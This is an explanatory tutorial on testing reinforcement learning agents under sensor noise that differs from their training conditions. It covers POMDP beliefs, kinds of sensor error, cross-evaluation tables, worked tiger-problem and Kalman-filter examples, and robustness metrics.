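# Testing reinforcement learning agents under sensor noise they were not trained on

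## Agents, noisy sensors and what changes between training and testing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Researchers have applied it to games, energy markets and controlling physical machines. An agent that controls a machine depends on sensors, which make errors. In 2018, Packer and colleagues noted in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers commonly trained and evaluated their agents in one fixed environment, so sensor quality was fixed too. Some later benchmarks deliberately change the conditions after training, including sensor error.

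### A drone that does not know quite where it is

Joshi, Kapur and Kandath (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning based Obstacle Avoidance for UAVs under Measurement Uncertainty*, trained a small drone to fly at constant height past a few obstacles to a target. Their set-up illustrates nearly all the terms needed here. At each time step the environment is in some *state*, here the true positions of the drone, obstacles and target. The agent receives four numbers: the distances along two axes to the target and to the nearest obstacle. It then chooses an *action*, a direction and a speed, and the environment returns a *reward*, which is always a single number. The reward is +1000 for coming within 10 centimetres of the target and −1000 for hitting an obstacle or running out of time. At any other step it is a penalty that grows with the drone's distance from the target. An *episode*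 is one flight, from a random starting point until the drone reaches the target, crashes or runs out of time.

The *policy* is the rule that turns what the agent receives into an action. Textbooks write it π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so as to raise the expected *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come:

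G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. We can also interpret γ by imagining that the episode ends at each step with probability 1 − γ.

The drone's position estimate is x̂ = x + η, where x is the true coordinate and η is the sensor's error. Joshi and colleagues computed the reward from x, not x̂, so a drone that flies into a pillar loses 1000 points however far away the pillar seemed. Scores can be compared across sensors only because this keeps the task the same while the quality of the agent's information changes.

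### The observation model and the belief

If the agent could read the state exactly, its problem would be a *Markov decision process*. The probability of the next state, P(s′|s,a), would depend only on the present state and action, so the agent wouldn't need to remember earlier ones. A noisy sensor makes the problem a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) is the standard account. A POMDP adds a set of possible observations and an *observation model* Z(o|s), the probability of reading o when the true state is s. In the paper's version, the reading can also depend on the last action. Z puts all its probability on the true state when the sensor is perfect, and spreads it over many wrong readings when the sensor is poor.

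An agent in this position can keep a *belief*, a probability b(s) for every state the world might be in. After an action a and a new reading o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = Z(o|s′) · Σₛ P(s′|s,a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o|b,a)

The sum updates the old belief to account for the movement. The factor Z(o|s′) then gives more weight to states that make the reading likely and less to the rest, and the divisor makes the probabilities add up to 1.

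Suppose the drone hovers next to a pillar, and a crude sensor reports only whether the pillar is on the left or the right. Each reading is correct with probability 0.8. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the pillar is on the left. One "left" reading raises this belief to 0.8, and a second raises it to 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. If a "right" reading follows, the belief drops back to 0.8.

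All of this assumes that Z is correct. Kaelbling and colleagues state that the belief equals the true probability because the estimator uses a correct model of the sensor and the world. If the sensor in the example degrades until it is correct only 60 per cent of the time, but the agent still computes with 0.8, its belief after two "left" readings is still 0.94, although the drone is on the left in only 69 per cent of such cases.

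### Why memory helps

The simplest policy for a noisy sensor maps the latest reading to an action. Kaelbling and colleagues call this naive, and give the example of a robot in an office building that sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. Without memory, the robot must do the same thing in every place that looks the same. Acting on the belief solves this problem, because the belief contains all the information from past actions and readings that is relevant to the present state.

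Computing exact beliefs requires knowing Z and P, which a learning agent rarely does, so its policy usually takes in a stretch of history instead. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) compares two ways of supplying that history. One stacks the four most recent observations and actions into a single input. The other passes the last 32 through a recurrent network, which compresses them into a running summary used in place of the state.

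If the drone hovers and averages n independent readings, the typical error shrinks by a factor of √n, so sixteen readings reduce an error of one metre to 25 centimetres. Averaging is harder in flight because old readings refer to old positions, so an estimator has to update its estimate as the drone moves. Joshi and colleagues gave their network only the current observation, but in some tests they put a filter between the sensor and the network to combine readings in this way.

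Memory helps an agent only when missing information hurts its performance. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) calls a task "memory-improvable" if agents with more information about the state do much better than agents with less, other things being roughly equal. It classes Gaussian noise as a simple form of partial observability and names harder ones, such as objects hidden from view or an opponent's unknown intentions. Results about sensor accuracy are not enough to draw conclusions about these harder forms.

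### Four kinds of sensor error

| Kind of error | What the agent receives | What sets the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | the true value with probability p, otherwise a wrong one | p |
| Zero-mean Gaussian noise | the true value plus a fresh random error at each step, bell-shaped around zero | standard deviation σ |
| Constant bias | the true value plus the same offset μ every time | μ |
| Dropped reading | nothing, or a zero, with some fixed probability; otherwise the true value | the probability of a drop |

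*Misreadings* are a suitable noise model for sensors with a few possible outputs. With two outputs, the sensor is perfect at p = 1 and useless at p = 0.5. Below 0.5 it becomes informative again, but only for an agent that has learned to reverse its readings.

For *Gaussian noise*, the standard deviation σ is informative only relative to the scale of the task. The drone's target has a radius of 0.1 metres, so a σ of 0.1 blurs the final approach, while a σ of 1.0 is ten times the target's radius. Papers also differ in whether they report the standard deviation or its square, the variance. Jeen and colleagues give a variance of 0.2, which is a standard deviation of about 0.45.

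*Bias*, unlike random noise, never averages out. If a thousand readings are all 15 centimetres too far to the left, their mean is too. Consistent with this, Joshi and colleagues found that their filters helped against random noise but not against a pure offset.

*Dropped readings* cause harm through the value that replaces the missing one. Jeen and colleagues set the whole state to zeros with probability 0.2 at each step. On the drone, zeros in all four inputs would mean that it has reached its target and is touching an obstacle at once.

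On real equipment, sensors can also get stuck at one value and observations can arrive late. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) presents tests that include both faults.

### Which part of the problem shifts

Noise can also enter after the agent has chosen. Gusts and worn motors may give the drone a slightly different velocity from the one the policy commanded, even when it knows its position exactly. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, set out why this is a different problem. If ρ(ã|a) is the probability that the machine carries out ã when the policy chose a, one can average over ã and obtain a new transition rule:

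P′(s′|s,a) = ∫ P(s′|s,ã) ρ(ã|a) dã

Action noise can be treated as part of the environment's dynamics. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process with less predictable transitions, in which the agent still sees the true state and needs no memory. Observation noise cannot be removed this way. Bordne and Biedenkapp also say that the magnitudes of the two types of noise are not comparable, because action noise passes through the physics before it reaches the next state. For example, a σ of 0.1 on the sensor readings is not equivalent to a σ of 0.1 on the commands.

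Benchmarks classify the sources of change slightly differently. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses three "disruptors", for observations, actions and the environment. The observation disruptor takes in the true state and passes a perturbed one to the agent, but it can also perturb the reward, and time delays are one of the stated reasons for including it. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists six sources of change, with rewards and delays as separate entries.

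The most exact scheme comes from Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They write one step of interaction as a joint probability and split it into factors:

p(s,o,a,s′,r) = p(s) · p(o|s) · p(a|s,o) · p(s′|s,a) · p(r|s,a,s′)

Each factor belongs to a mechanism that can change independently of the others. In order, the mechanisms are the distribution of starting states, the observation mechanism, the way the hardware and software carry out the policy, the transition dynamics and the reward mechanism. The first factor counts as a separate mechanism only at the start of an episode, because later states follow from the dynamics. Action noise is part of the dynamics here, as in the integral above.

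To test a finished agent under another sensor accuracy is to change p(o|s), which is Z under another name, and to hold the other four mechanisms fixed. The network's weights stay frozen. The behaviour changes all the same, as one can see by writing out the chance that an agent without memory takes action a in true state s:

Pr(a|s) = Σₒ π(a|o) Z(o|s)

When Z changes and π stays fixed, the drone acts differently in the same place, so it then flies through different places and collects different rewards. Wibowo and colleagues treat the differences in places and rewards as effects of the shift, not as further shifts.

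They also show that the readings alone may not reveal a change. In their example, an agent with a camera begins each episode on one of two sides. At first, 70 per cent of episodes begin on the left and the camera is accurate. Then the share beginning on the left falls to 30 per cent and, at the same time, the camera starts swapping the sides. The agent observes "left" 70 per cent of the time in both cases, so it can detect the change only from the consequences of its own movements.

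They advise claiming robustness only for the mechanisms and changes tested, since the ranking of methods varied with the component that shifted. None of the eleven published protocols they mapped as illustrations changed the observation mechanism, but they do not infer that such tests are missing from the wider literature.

### Conditions, runs and configurations

An agent's *training condition* is the sensor accuracy it learned with. Its *test condition* is the sensor accuracy it is scored with once learning has stopped. A test is *in-distribution* when the two are the same. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) bases this on the distribution of the noise, so a test with new random errors on every flight is still in-distribution if the errors are drawn from the same distribution as in training.

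When training and test conditions differ, it matters whether the test lies inside or outside the training range. Jeen and colleagues trained agents on simulated bodies with mass and damping scaled to 0.5 and 1.5 times their normal values. Testing at 1.0, between these values, requires *interpolation*, while testing at 2.0, beyond them, requires *extrapolation*. Similarly, for a drone trained with σ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 metres, a test at 0.3 is interpolation, while a test at 1.0 or with a perfect sensor (σ = 0) is extrapolation. An agent trained at a single sensor accuracy has no range to interpolate within, so testing it at any other accuracy, better or worse, is extrapolation.

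Training is partly random. A *seed* is the number that initializes the random-number generator, which determines the network's initial weights, the obstacle positions and the sensor errors. A *run* is one complete training from one seed, and it produces one agent. A *configuration* is one setting of the hyperparameters, the quantities the experimenter chooses before training, such as the discount factor and the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights).

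Scores therefore vary by chance with both the test episodes and the training run. Joshi and colleagues trained one agent at each of three noise levels and flew each agent for 1,000 simulated episodes per test setting. That measures those three agents precisely but doesn't show how well an agent trained the same way from another seed would fly. Chen and colleagues used five training seeds but only 20 episodes per condition, so they measured each agent less precisely but can better estimate how well the training method works across seeds.

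An in-distribution score measures how well an agent performs with the sensor it was trained on. The agent that does best under its training condition might also do best with a worse or better sensor, or its success might depend on an error pattern that another sensor does not share. To find out, one has to score each agent over many runs at several sensor accuracies and report the medians and quartiles in a cross-evaluation table, with a row for each training condition and a column for each test condition.

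## How to build and read a table of training and test accuracies

Filling in a cross-evaluation table takes six steps.

1. Choose the sensor accuracies. The test conditions should include every training condition, so that each agent also gets an in-distribution score, and some accuracies outside the training range.
2. Train several agents at each training accuracy, from different seeds, and keep everything else about the training the same.
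3. Freeze the finished agents: their weights, and also any statistics they use to rescale their inputs.
4. Fix one set of test episodes, meaning the starting states and the random numbers that produce the sensor errors.
5. Run every agent through these episodes at every test accuracy, and compute the reward from the true state.
6. Summarise the scores of the runs in each cell, for example by their median and quartiles.

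*Convex Is Back* (Koutas, Hettegger and colleagues, 2025) includes such tables for the tiger problem, a small guessing game. Agents were trained at accuracies of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and those trained at 1.0 were tested at six accuracies from 0.5, where the sensor is useless, to 1.0. Each score used 100,000 simulated samples. Simulated robots are slower to run, so tests on them use fewer samples. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) trained 12 agents per setting and averaged results over 20 test episodes per condition.

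The in-distribution scores need a separate test, because the rewards logged during training can be very different. When Zhao and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker with observation noise of σ = 0.2, its average return was 1,424 during training, but the finished agents averaged 3,036 at the same noise level. An agent tries random actions while it learns, which probably explains much of the gap.

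### What to freeze and what to hold equal

Input statistics are easy to overlook in step 3. The agents of Zhao and colleagues, like many others, rescaled their observations with a running mean filter, which tracks the typical size of each reading. Suppose a reading normally has a standard deviation of 1, and the test sensor adds noise with the same standard deviation. The combined standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. A filter that divides by the running standard deviation and keeps updating would gradually shrink all readings by 29 per cent. The agent would then be adapting to the test sensor, and its score would depend on how many test episodes came before.

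If an agent acts on beliefs, the tester must choose whether to compute them with the sensor's new accuracy or the old one, because the belief formula includes that accuracy. Using the new value tests how the policy performs on unfamiliar beliefs, while using the old value tests what happens when nobody has noticed that the sensor changed. Koutas and colleagues gave their networks beliefs as input. For the agents trained at an accuracy of 1.0, the update must have used the new value, since with the old one two contradictory observations would make Bayes' rule divide by zero. These agents' scores therefore measure performance when the sensor's new accuracy is known.

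Steps 4 and 5 keep the task equal for all agents. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) applies the same principles to language-model agents, some of which learned from a grader that was wrong 10 per cent of the time. Agents are always scored on true success, whatever the noisy grader reported. One test is a challenge set, identical for every agent, in which only the first attempt at each write request fails. The main test runs each of 200 tasks under four schedules of faults, for a total of 800 episodes. Because episodes of the same task tend to resemble each other, the error margins come from resampling whole tasks and whole training runs instead of treating the episodes as independent.

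### The tiger problem

The tiger problem is small enough to work out such a table by hand. In Kaelbling and colleagues' version, an agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. At each step it can open a door or listen. If it listens, it loses 1 point and hears the tiger on the left or the right, and what it hears is correct with probability p. It gains 10 points for opening the safe door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. After it opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

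Opening a door without listening scores (10 − 100) ÷ 2 = −45 points on average, so it is better to listen first. Koutas and colleagues calculate that, with only one decision left, opening a door is better than listening when the agent is more than 90 per cent sure that the door is safe. With more decisions left, it can be better to keep listening until the agent is even more certain.

Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger a set number of times more on one side than on the other. That lead should be two when the accuracy is 0.85 and five when it is 0.65.

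A simpler version of the game has exact formulas. There is no discounting, and the episode ends when a door opens, as it also does in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020). The agent waits for a lead of k hearings and then opens the door on the other side. Each hearing multiplies the odds in favour of its side by p/(1 − p), and two opposite hearings cancel out, so only the lead matters. With r = (1 − p)/p, the probability of opening the safe door is

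P = 1 ÷ (1 + rᵏ)

The expected number of listens, L, follows from the average movement of the lead. Each hearing moves it towards the tiger's true side by 2p − 1 on average. When the agent stops, the lead is k on the true side with probability P and k on the wrong side otherwise, which averages k(2P − 1). Dividing this total by the movement per hearing gives

L = k/(2p − 1) · (1 − rᵏ)/(1 + rᵏ)

The expected return is 10P − 100(1 − P) − L, or

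110P − 100 − L

For example, with p = 0.85 and k = 2, r² is about 0.031. The agent opens the safe door 97 per cent of the time after an average of 2.68 listens, and its expected return is 3.99.

Trying different values of k shows that the best lead is 4 at accuracies of 0.65 and 0.75, 3 at 0.85, and 2 at 0.95. Some of these leads are only slightly better than the alternatives. At 0.65, a lead of 4 returns −9.80 and a lead of 5 returns −9.99. The difference is larger at 0.95, where a single hearing makes the agent 95 per cent sure, but opening at that point returns only 3.50, compared with 7.49 for waiting until the lead is 2.

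These leads differ from the 1998 figures because the original game goes on after a door opens. The agent starts listening again, so opening a door early doesn't spare it the points it loses by listening. Points per step therefore matter more than points per game. At an accuracy of 0.85, a lead of 2 earns 3.99 points in 3.68 steps (counting the step that opens the door), or 1.08 per step. A lead of 3 earns more per game, 5.16 points, but takes 5.24 steps, so it earns only 0.98 per step. At an accuracy of 0.65, the agent loses points on average in every game, and waiting longer means it plays fewer games. A lead of 4 loses 0.80 points per step and a lead of 5 loses 0.62. By this measure a lead of 6 would be slightly better, at 0.58, but the original game also discounts later rewards, which favours opening sooner.

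### Reading the table

Suppose that training works perfectly, so that each agent learns the best lead for its own sensor. Its lead then stays fixed in the tests. The cross-evaluation table for the simpler game looks like this:

| Training accuracy | Lead learned | Test at 0.65 | Test at 0.75 | Test at 0.85 | Test at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 4 | −9.80 | 0.85 | 4.19 | 5.55 |
| 0.75 | 4 | −9.80 | 0.85 | 4.19 | 5.55 |
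| 0.85 | 3 | −12.15 | 0.50 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| 0.95 | 2 | −18.39 | −4.20 | 3.99 | 7.49 |

The in-distribution scores are on the diagonal, from top left to bottom right: −9.80, 0.85, 5.16 and 7.49. The agent trained at 0.95 has the highest of these scores but is the worst of all on the poorest sensor, so the diagonal alone is not enough to choose an agent. On that sensor, it opens the tiger's door in 22 per cent of episodes, compared with 8 per cent for the agents that wait for a lead of 4.

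The diagonal is misleading because each score on it depends on both how good the agent is and how accurate its sensor is. The agents in the first two rows learned the same rule, but the one trained at 0.65 has an in-distribution score of −9.80 and the one trained at 0.75 has a score of 0.85, only because their sensors differ. No policy can score higher than −9.80 at an accuracy of 0.65, so the low score doesn't mean that the agent learned badly.

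Comparing agents within a column is therefore safest, because they all have the same sensor. Delecki, Wray and colleagues (2024) did this for the original tiger game in *Entropy-regularized Point-based Value Iteration*. They computed policies for an accuracy of 0.85 and tested them at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. One policy always took the action with the highest estimated value. The other chose partly at random, with the amount of randomness set by a parameter called the temperature. The partly random policy earned up to 22.62 points more at 0.6 and up to 11.81 more at 0.7, but no more at 0.9. Each gain is the largest over 30 temperatures, so the gains at 0.6 and 0.7 may come from different policies.

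A row shows how an agent's score changes with the sensor, but a trend along a row, or from one column to the next, may not continue outside the table. At an accuracy of 0.55, which is outside the tiger table, leads of 2, 3 and 4 return −38.07, −37.69 and −39.28. The largest lead is the worst of the three there, although larger leads look safer for a poor sensor within the table. The agent with a lead of 4 listens 15 times on average and still opens the tiger's door in 31 per cent of episodes.

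The formulas give exact values, but a real table contains estimates. At an accuracy of 0.65, the return of a single episode has a standard deviation of roughly 30 to 46 points, depending on the lead, because most of the variation comes from the 110-point difference between the doors. With 100 separate episodes for each agent, chance could easily hide the 2.4-point gap between leads of 3 and 4. Testing both agents on the same episodes reduces the number needed by well over half, because both hear the same sequence and their returns differ only through what happens after the agent with a lead of 3 opens its door.

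The tester can also make the errors match across columns. For each hearing, the tester draws a random number between 0 and 1, uses it in every column, and makes the hearing wrong if the number is larger than the accuracy p. All the errors at 0.85 then also occur at 0.65, along with some extra ones. It is best to draw the numbers for all time steps in advance, so that agents that act differently still get the same errors at the same steps.

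### Reducing a row to one number

Researchers who compare many agents often want a single score for each. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, propose running the policy in K perturbed test environments and averaging its returns:

J = (1/K) · Σ R(e)

where R(e) is the expected return in environment e. They also list the worst case over the perturbations as a separate measure, since a factory needs a controller that works on every robot, not just on the average one.

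Zhao and colleagues use the area under the return curve, which adds up the returns at increasing noise levels σ₁, σ₂, …, each multiplied by the step Δσ between levels:

AUC = Σ Δσ · R(σₙ)

With equal steps, the area is the average return multiplied by a constant, so the two always rank agents in the same order. The rankings can differ when the noise levels are unevenly spaced and the area weights each return by its own step. For example, an average over the levels 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 mostly reflects returns under mild noise, while an area gives more weight to the wide gap between 0.3 and 0.5.

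The *shortfall* is the best score known for a test condition minus the agent's own score, which removes the effect of the sensor's difficulty. At a test accuracy of 0.65, the agent trained at 0.95 has a shortfall of 8.6 points, while the agent trained at 0.65 has none, even though its return is negative. The average shortfall ranks agents in the same order as the average return, because it is the average of the column bests minus the agent's average return, and the column bests are the same for every agent. The largest shortfall in each row can give a different order.

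The next table applies these summaries to the tiger agents, first with all four test accuracies and then without the poorest.

| Summary | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return, all four tests | −2.78 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Worst return, all four tests | −18.39 | −12.15 | −9.80 |
| Largest shortfall, all four tests | 8.6 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Average return, without 0.65 | 2.43 | 4.10 | 3.53 |
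| Worst return, without 0.65 | −4.20 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Largest shortfall, without 0.65 | 5.1 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

With all four tests, the lead of 4 wins by every measure. Without the test at 0.65, the lead of 3 has the best average and the smallest maximum shortfall, while the lead of 4 still has the best worst case. The lead of 2 has the highest in-distribution score but is last by all of these measures. The choice of tests and summary can therefore change which agent wins, even though the agents are the same. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues leave it to the experimenter to decide which perturbations matter.

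An unweighted average treats every test condition as equally important. If the user knows that the sensor's accuracy will be 0.95 on most days and only rarely 0.65, a weighted average is more useful. The worst case can be reported without knowing how often each accuracy will occur, but it usually comes from the column for the least accurate sensor, so it mostly repeats that column and leaves out the others.

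### Fraction retained, and a study in which it misleads

Many papers report the percentage of its original return that an agent retains under noise. This measure is easy to understand but works only if zero is a meaningful point on the reward scale. In the tiger table, the agent trained at 0.95 falls from 7.49 to −4.20 when tested at 0.75, so its retention is −56 per cent. The agent trained at 0.65 improves from −9.80 to 5.55 when tested at 0.95, and its retention is −57 per cent. The percentages are almost the same, although the first agent did much worse than before and the second did much better. Adding 100 points to every episode's return would leave all the policies unchanged but would raise the first agent's retention from −56 to 89 per cent.

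Even when returns are never negative, the fraction retained can favour the wrong agent. In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023) compared four agents on simulated bodies that walk, swim or reach. One was soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards an agent for keeping its actions random as well as for doing the task. The other three build on SAC. MIRACLE instead encourages each action to stay close to the agent's usual distribution of actions. The last two are rewarded for simple sequences of actions. LZ-SAC gets a bonus for sequences that a standard compression program can shorten, and SPAC for sequences that a neural network can predict.

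Saanum and colleagues trained five agents of each kind with perfect sensors. They then added Gaussian noise to the observations at the seven levels from 0.01 to 0.5 mentioned above and tested each agent for 50 episodes per level. They left out one of their eight tasks because only LZ-SAC had reliably learned it.

LZ-SAC had the highest average return of the four agents at every noise level because it started from a higher score. It would still rank as the least robust by the fraction of noise-free performance retained, since it kept 28 per cent, less than SAC (30 per cent), MIRACLE or SPAC. In the hopping, running and walking tasks, SPAC's return without noise was only about 75 per cent of LZ-SAC's, so SPAC would have to retain more than 37 per cent of its return to match LZ-SAC retaining 28 per cent.

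For someone choosing an agent for a robot with noisy sensors, the return under noise matters most, and LZ-SAC is the best choice. The fraction retained measures how much the agent's success depends on accurate readings. An agent that ignored its sensors would retain 100 per cent of its return, however badly it performed.

Saanum and colleagues go further and argue that the preference for simple sequences itself makes LZ-SAC robust. They point out that SAC also did better than MIRACLE and SPAC without noise, but lost this advantage at the highest noise levels, while LZ-SAC stayed ahead. The comparison between LZ-SAC and SAC supports their argument less well, because LZ-SAC retained a slightly smaller share of its noise-free performance than SAC did. Its proportional lead over SAC therefore did not grow under noise, and its better performance without noise is enough to explain that lead.

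### The best score known is not always the specialist's

Computing a shortfall requires a good reference score for each column. The natural choice is the score of the specialist, the agent trained under that test condition. In the tiger table, the specialist is always the best because each agent has learned the optimal rule. With real training, the specialist may not be the best.

*When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the lowest score in the column for a noisy test came from learning under that same noise. The noise affects language-model agents, not physical sensors, and the agents store skills as they gain experience. In tests without noise, learning from clean experience raised the score from 79.58 to 90.00. In tests with one type of noise, the agent scored 83.75 before any learning, 77.50 after clean learning and 71.25 after learning under the same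 noise.

The agent trained with a clean sensor scores 6.25 points below the best score in the column, but it would appear to beat the standard by 6.25 points if the specialist were the reference. The best score belongs to the agent that had learned nothing, so a row for an untrained agent or a simple fixed rule is worth adding to every cross-evaluation table. An agent's shortfall can also grow without a new test if somebody finds a better policy for the same sensor.

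### An upper limit for each sensor

The best known score shows only what some agent has achieved. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) computes an upper bound on the expected reward of any policy that uses a given sensor. The bound holds for every training method and every kind of policy, including policies that remember all past readings.

For a task with a single decision and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound depends on two quantities. One is q, the best expected reward that an agent can get without looking at its sensor. The other is the mutual information I, which measures how much a reading reveals about the state on average. The bound is the largest reward x, between 0 and 1, for which

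x · log(x/q) + (1 − x) · log((1 − x)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

The left side measures how far x is from q. A sensor that provides no information has I = 0, so x cannot be larger than q. The more information the sensor provides, the more the reward can exceed the reward for acting without it.

For example, in a tiger game with one free hearing, the agent has to open a door straight away and gets 1 for the safe door and 0 for the tiger's. Without the hearing, q is 0.5. A hearing with an accuracy of 0.85 carries 0.39 bits of information, and the largest x that satisfies the inequality is 0.85. An agent can reach 0.85 by opening the door opposite the sound, so the bound is exact in this case.

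For tasks with several decisions, Majumdar and colleagues apply the same inequality repeatedly, working backwards from the last step. The resulting bound is usually somewhat higher than the reward any policy can earn. They tested this on a robot that has five steps to reach a goal without falling into lava. The sequence "left, right, right" leads to the goal from every starting position, so the robot can earn 3.425 without using its sensor. The computed bound for a useless sensor is 3.5. A poor sensor hardly limits performance in this task, and a cross-evaluation table might show little difference between accuracies for that reason alone.

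In a harder test, a robot had to choose one of ten manoeuvres to get past six randomly placed cylinders, using a depth sensor that measures distances along ten rays. Majumdar and colleagues trained neural networks for several noise levels. The network for a noise level of 0.1 did better than the upper bound for 0.4, so no amount of training at 0.4 could match it. With a five-ray sensor, the upper bound on the probability of getting through safely was 0.79, while a network with fifty rays reached about 0.86. These bounds come from random samples and hold with 95 per cent confidence.

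A cross-evaluation table can include such bounds as an extra row. The best possible score for each sensor lies between the highest score in its column and the bound. If these two scores are close, better training can gain little at that sensor accuracy, and only a better sensor would help. If they are far apart, either the agents are poor or the bound is loose, and the table alone is not enough to tell which.

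The method needs a formula for how likely each reading is in each state, although a simulator is enough for the robot's movements. It also needs a limited number of actions and goes through every sequence of them, so it suits short tasks best. For the lava problem it took about 0.2 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for computing the best policy exactly. The bound for a sensor applies to the best policy for that sensor, so an agent that learned with a different sensor may perform far below it.

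## Why success at the training accuracy may not carry over

In the tiger table, every agent had learned the best rule for its own sensor, yet most still fell short on other sensors. A well-trained agent can therefore do poorly at a new accuracy, although bad training can make the result worse. The causes below can all occur in the same agent.

### A policy builds in how far to trust its sensor

The tiger agents' trust in their hearing is the number of hearings they wait for. For sensors that return a number, the simplest counterpart is the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy readings. Suppose a drone drifts along a line, moving at each step by a random amount with variance Q = 1, and its position sensor adds a zero-mean error with variance R. The filter keeps an estimate x̂ and corrects it after each reading y:

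x̂ ← x̂ + K(y − x̂)

The *gain* K lies between 0 and 1. With K = 1 the filter uses only the latest reading, and with a small K it mostly keeps its old estimate.

After a correction, the remaining error has three independent parts: the old error and the new drift, both multiplied by 1 − K, and the sensor's error multiplied by K. Their variances add up. If the sensor in the test has noise variance R′, the error variance P settles where

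P = (1 − K)²(P + Q) + K²R′

and solving for P gives

P = [(1 − K)²Q + K²R′] ÷ [K(2 − K)]

When R′ = R, the gain K that minimises the squared error satisfies K²/(1 − K) = Q/R, so training to minimise that error should end up near this value. For R = 0.1, K is about 0.916, so the latest reading gets about 92 per cent of the weight. For R = 10, K is about 0.270, so the filter averages over many readings.

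The following cross-evaluation table shows the error variance of three filters whose gains stay fixed during the test. Lower numbers are better.

| Training noise variance | Gain | Test at 0 | Test at 0.1 | Test at 1 | Test at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.916 | 0.007 | 0.092 | 0.85 | 8.46 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 4.64 |
| 10 | 0.270 | 1.14 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 2.70 |

Outside its training condition, the filter trained on the accurate sensor has the larger absolute increase in error over the specialist, while the filter trained on the noisy sensor has the larger relative increase. On the noisy sensor, the filter trained at 0.1 has an error variance of 8.46 and the specialist has 2.70, a difference of 5.76 and a ratio of about 3.1. On the accurate sensor, the filter trained at 10 has an error variance of 1.16 and the specialist has 0.092, a difference of only 1.06 but a ratio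 of 12.6. If the reward is minus the squared error, the shortfall measures the absolute difference. The ratio may matter more for a drone that has to land on a small target.

The two filters also fail in different ways. The one trained at 0.1 follows every random jump of a bad sensor. The one trained at 10 lags behind the drone because it keeps averaging in old readings, and even with a perfect sensor this lag leaves an error variance of 1.14.

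The error P rises linearly with the noise variance R′, with slope K/(2 − K). Each extra unit of noise variance adds 0.85 to the error of the filter trained at 0.1, but only 0.16 to that of the filter trained at 10. The lines cross at a noise variance of about 1.64. A user who expects a noise variance below that should prefer the filter trained at 0.1, even if neither filter has been tested at the level they expect.

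Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, prove that a trade-off of this kind holds for a broad class of linear filters. Their motivating example is a vehicle that estimates its position from a camera, using error statistics learned in clear weather, and then drives in rain. They define a filter's sensitivity as the rate at which its error grows with the sensor's noise, and look for the least sensitive filter that stays within a given error limit under the training condition. Lowering that limit raises the lowest sensitivity a filter can achieve. The proof applies to systems that settle down without control, so it does not cover a drifting drone, but the slopes above show the same trade-off.

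Their solution also bears on how to train. Dividing through by the trade-off parameter λ turns their formula for the best gain into the formula for an ordinary Kalman filter designed for noise variance R + 1/λ. In this model, then, designing a filter for a somewhat worse sensor than the real one makes it less sensitive to noise with the least loss of performance.

All of this assumes that the filter's model is right apart from R. *The Fragility of Noise Estimation in Kalman Filter: Optimization Can Handle Model-Misspecification* (2021) found that filters with optimised noise parameters could beat filters that used the true noise covariance. A trained agent may likewise do best when it trusts its sensor more or less than the sensor's real accuracy warrants, because the mismatch makes up for some other fault in the agent.

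### When the estimate steers the machine

The filter above only estimates the drone's state. An agent also acts on its estimate, and its actions change what it will observe next, so a small error can lead to larger ones. Control engineers study this with the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem, in which the machine is linear, all noise is Gaussian, and the controller minimizes a sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. The optimal controller provably tolerates large changes in how strongly the machine responds if it has exact measurements of the state, but this tolerance can be arbitrarily small if it has only noisy, partial readings.

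Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, show that learned controllers can be as fragile as optimal ones. They tried 100,000 random policies on a well-known unstable system from 1978 and kept the best, which performed only 8 per cent worse than the optimal controller. But that policy would no longer keep the system stable if the system responded to commands 0.6 per cent more strongly than it did in training. For the optimal controller, an increase of 0.07 per cent would be enough.

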